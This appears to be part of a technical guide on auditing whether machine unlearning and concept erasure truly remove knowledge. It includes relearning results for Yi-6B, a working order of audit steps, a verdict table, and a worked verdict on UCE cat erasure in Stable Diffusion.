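*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* compares internal measures with relearning on the same language models. One of its measures, the mean PCA distance, is how far each layer's activations have moved in the plane of the original model's two main directions of variation, averaged over layers. The table shows results for Yi-6B, which scored 78.9% on the data to forget and 65.5% on the data to keep before unlearning. GA is gradient ascent, and WAGLE restricts the update to influential weights.

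| Unlearning run | Distance | Accuracy on forgotten data | Relearning data | Forgotten data afterwards | Kept data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, lowest learning rate | 9.6 | 16.8% | Forgotten data | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| GA, middle rate | 11.5 | 9.1% | Forgotten data | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| GA, highest rate | 133.2 | 0.05% | Forgotten data | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| WAGLE, lower rate | 11.8 | 37.8% | Half the kept data | 46.9% | 58.3% |
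| WAGLE, higher rate | 26.0 | 27.8% | Unrelated data | 31.5% | 53.5% |

The two kinds of measure agree on the three GA runs. The two models with small distances recovered completely, and the one with a very large distance did not recover. Accuracy before relearning separates them less clearly because it had collapsed in all three. But the model that did not recover had also lost nearly everything else, so its large distance mostly reflects general damage.

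The WAGLE runs show how much agreement between the measures depends on the training data. Two models had almost the same distance, 11.5 and 11.8, yet one recovered fully and the other gained only nine points. The models differed in unlearning method and in what they trained on afterwards. The paper calls the WAGLE result "seemingly irreversible", but neither WAGLE run trained on the forgotten data, and 10% of that data restored performance in the paper's main experiments. The result is therefore evidence that the model resists resurgence, but it doesn't establish the relearning cost.

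All of these comparisons measure recovery against the original model. In several runs, the relearned model was more accurate than the original, so some of its accuracy must have come from the new training. Comparing it with a model retrained without the data would show how much.

### A working order

The following order starts with checks that can make later ones unnecessary.

| Step | Access needed | Compute |
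|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Images from both models | 600 images for 200 candidate units, of which 400 come from the original model and can serve other methods |
| Map of changed weights | Both weight files | No image generation |
| Probes | Activations of both models, and ideally of a reference | Can reuse images from the eligibility step |
| Frozen-weight tests | Erased weights; also the original model for activation directions | About 1.5 hours on four A100 GPUs per pairing for SAE-Audit; added noise needs only sampling |
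| Unrelated fine-tuning | Erased weights and a set of screened images | 1,000 steps in most runs of *Unstable Unlearning*, plus images at each checkpoint |
| Relearning against a reference | Erased weights, images of the concept and a reference model | About four minutes for 500 DreamBooth steps on a consumer card, plus the reference |

Unrelated fine-tuning may take less GPU time than SAE-Audit, but it comes later because a frozen-weight result is easier to interpret and because adding noise takes less GPU time than either. The reference accounts for most of the GPU time in the last step, unless the tester uses an invented concept.

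An auditor can sometimes stop early because of the weight map, for instance when it shows that a developer changed only the text encoder. The map can also correct assumptions about a method. MACE comes as a complete merged model, but Shi and colleagues found that its text encoder was identical to the original.

An outside auditor who has only the erased weights cannot make the map or take activation directions from the original model. The auditor can still add noise, learn word vectors and run both kinds of fine-tuning. The ceiling is also unknown without the original model, so the auditor should report recovery rates without scaling them.

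### From results to a verdict

The decision table assumes that the tester has run the random controls and checked unrelated prompts for damage.

| Results | Supported verdict |
|---|---|
| The erased model still draws the concept for ordinary prompts | Erasure failed; report no depth |
| Deleting a module or restoring the old text encoder brings the concept back | Suppressed |
| The concept returns after fine-tuning on images that could not have taught it | Suppressed |
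| The erased model relearns the concept much faster than a never-trained reference, on the same images | Suppressed, at least in part |
| The concept returns with a direction or latent from the original model, random controls stay near the floor, and there is no reference | Probably suppressed |
| A probe detects the concept, but no test makes the model draw it | Undecided |
| No test brings the concept back, but the model also fails on unrelated prompts | Undecided, because damage could explain it |
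| No test brings the concept back, unrelated prompts work, and there is no reference | No evidence of retention under these tests |

To call a concept "removed", a tester would need a reference model never trained on that concept and would have to show that the erased model matches it on every step after the weight map. The tolerance for a match can come from the differences between several references trained with different seeds. The tester would also have to fine-tune both the text encoder and the denoiser, try several learning rates, and check for hardening. Matching the reference on relearning cost alone is not enough, because a hardened model can do so while keeping the concept.

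The table has two "undecided" rows because forcing a verdict would hide the weakness of the tests. When Yang and Yeung based their limits on the reference's own results, they could certify an unlearned model in only 15 of 45 cases and reported no verdict for the others.

### A verdict on UCE and cats

The cat model that Shi and colleagues made with UCE passes the eligibility step because it still generated a cat in only 5 of the 171 otherwise sound units. The weight map shows changes only in the key and value matrices.

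No published probe covers this checkpoint. In the frozen-weight tests, adding the concept direction brought cats back far more often than adding a random one, including on new scenes and when human raters judged the images. In an earlier version of the procedure, passing the erased model's activations through the autoencoder and back, without adding any direction, raised the share of cat images by 16 to 34 percentage points. The autoencoder was trained on the original model's activations, including those for cats, so this test also supplied some outside information, though less directly.

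The last two steps are missing for cats, and UCE's resistance to unrelated fine-tuning on other objects is weak evidence of removal. The results fit the "probably suppressed" row, and an evaluator could defend this verdict:

UCE stopped this copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4 from drawing cats for most ordinary prompts, but it probably did not remove the concept. When testers added a fixed activation pattern from the original model, a detector found a cat in 7 of 48 new images. It found none when they added a random pattern of the same size. We cannot say how much of the concept remains without the same test and a relearning run on a comparable model that never saw cats.
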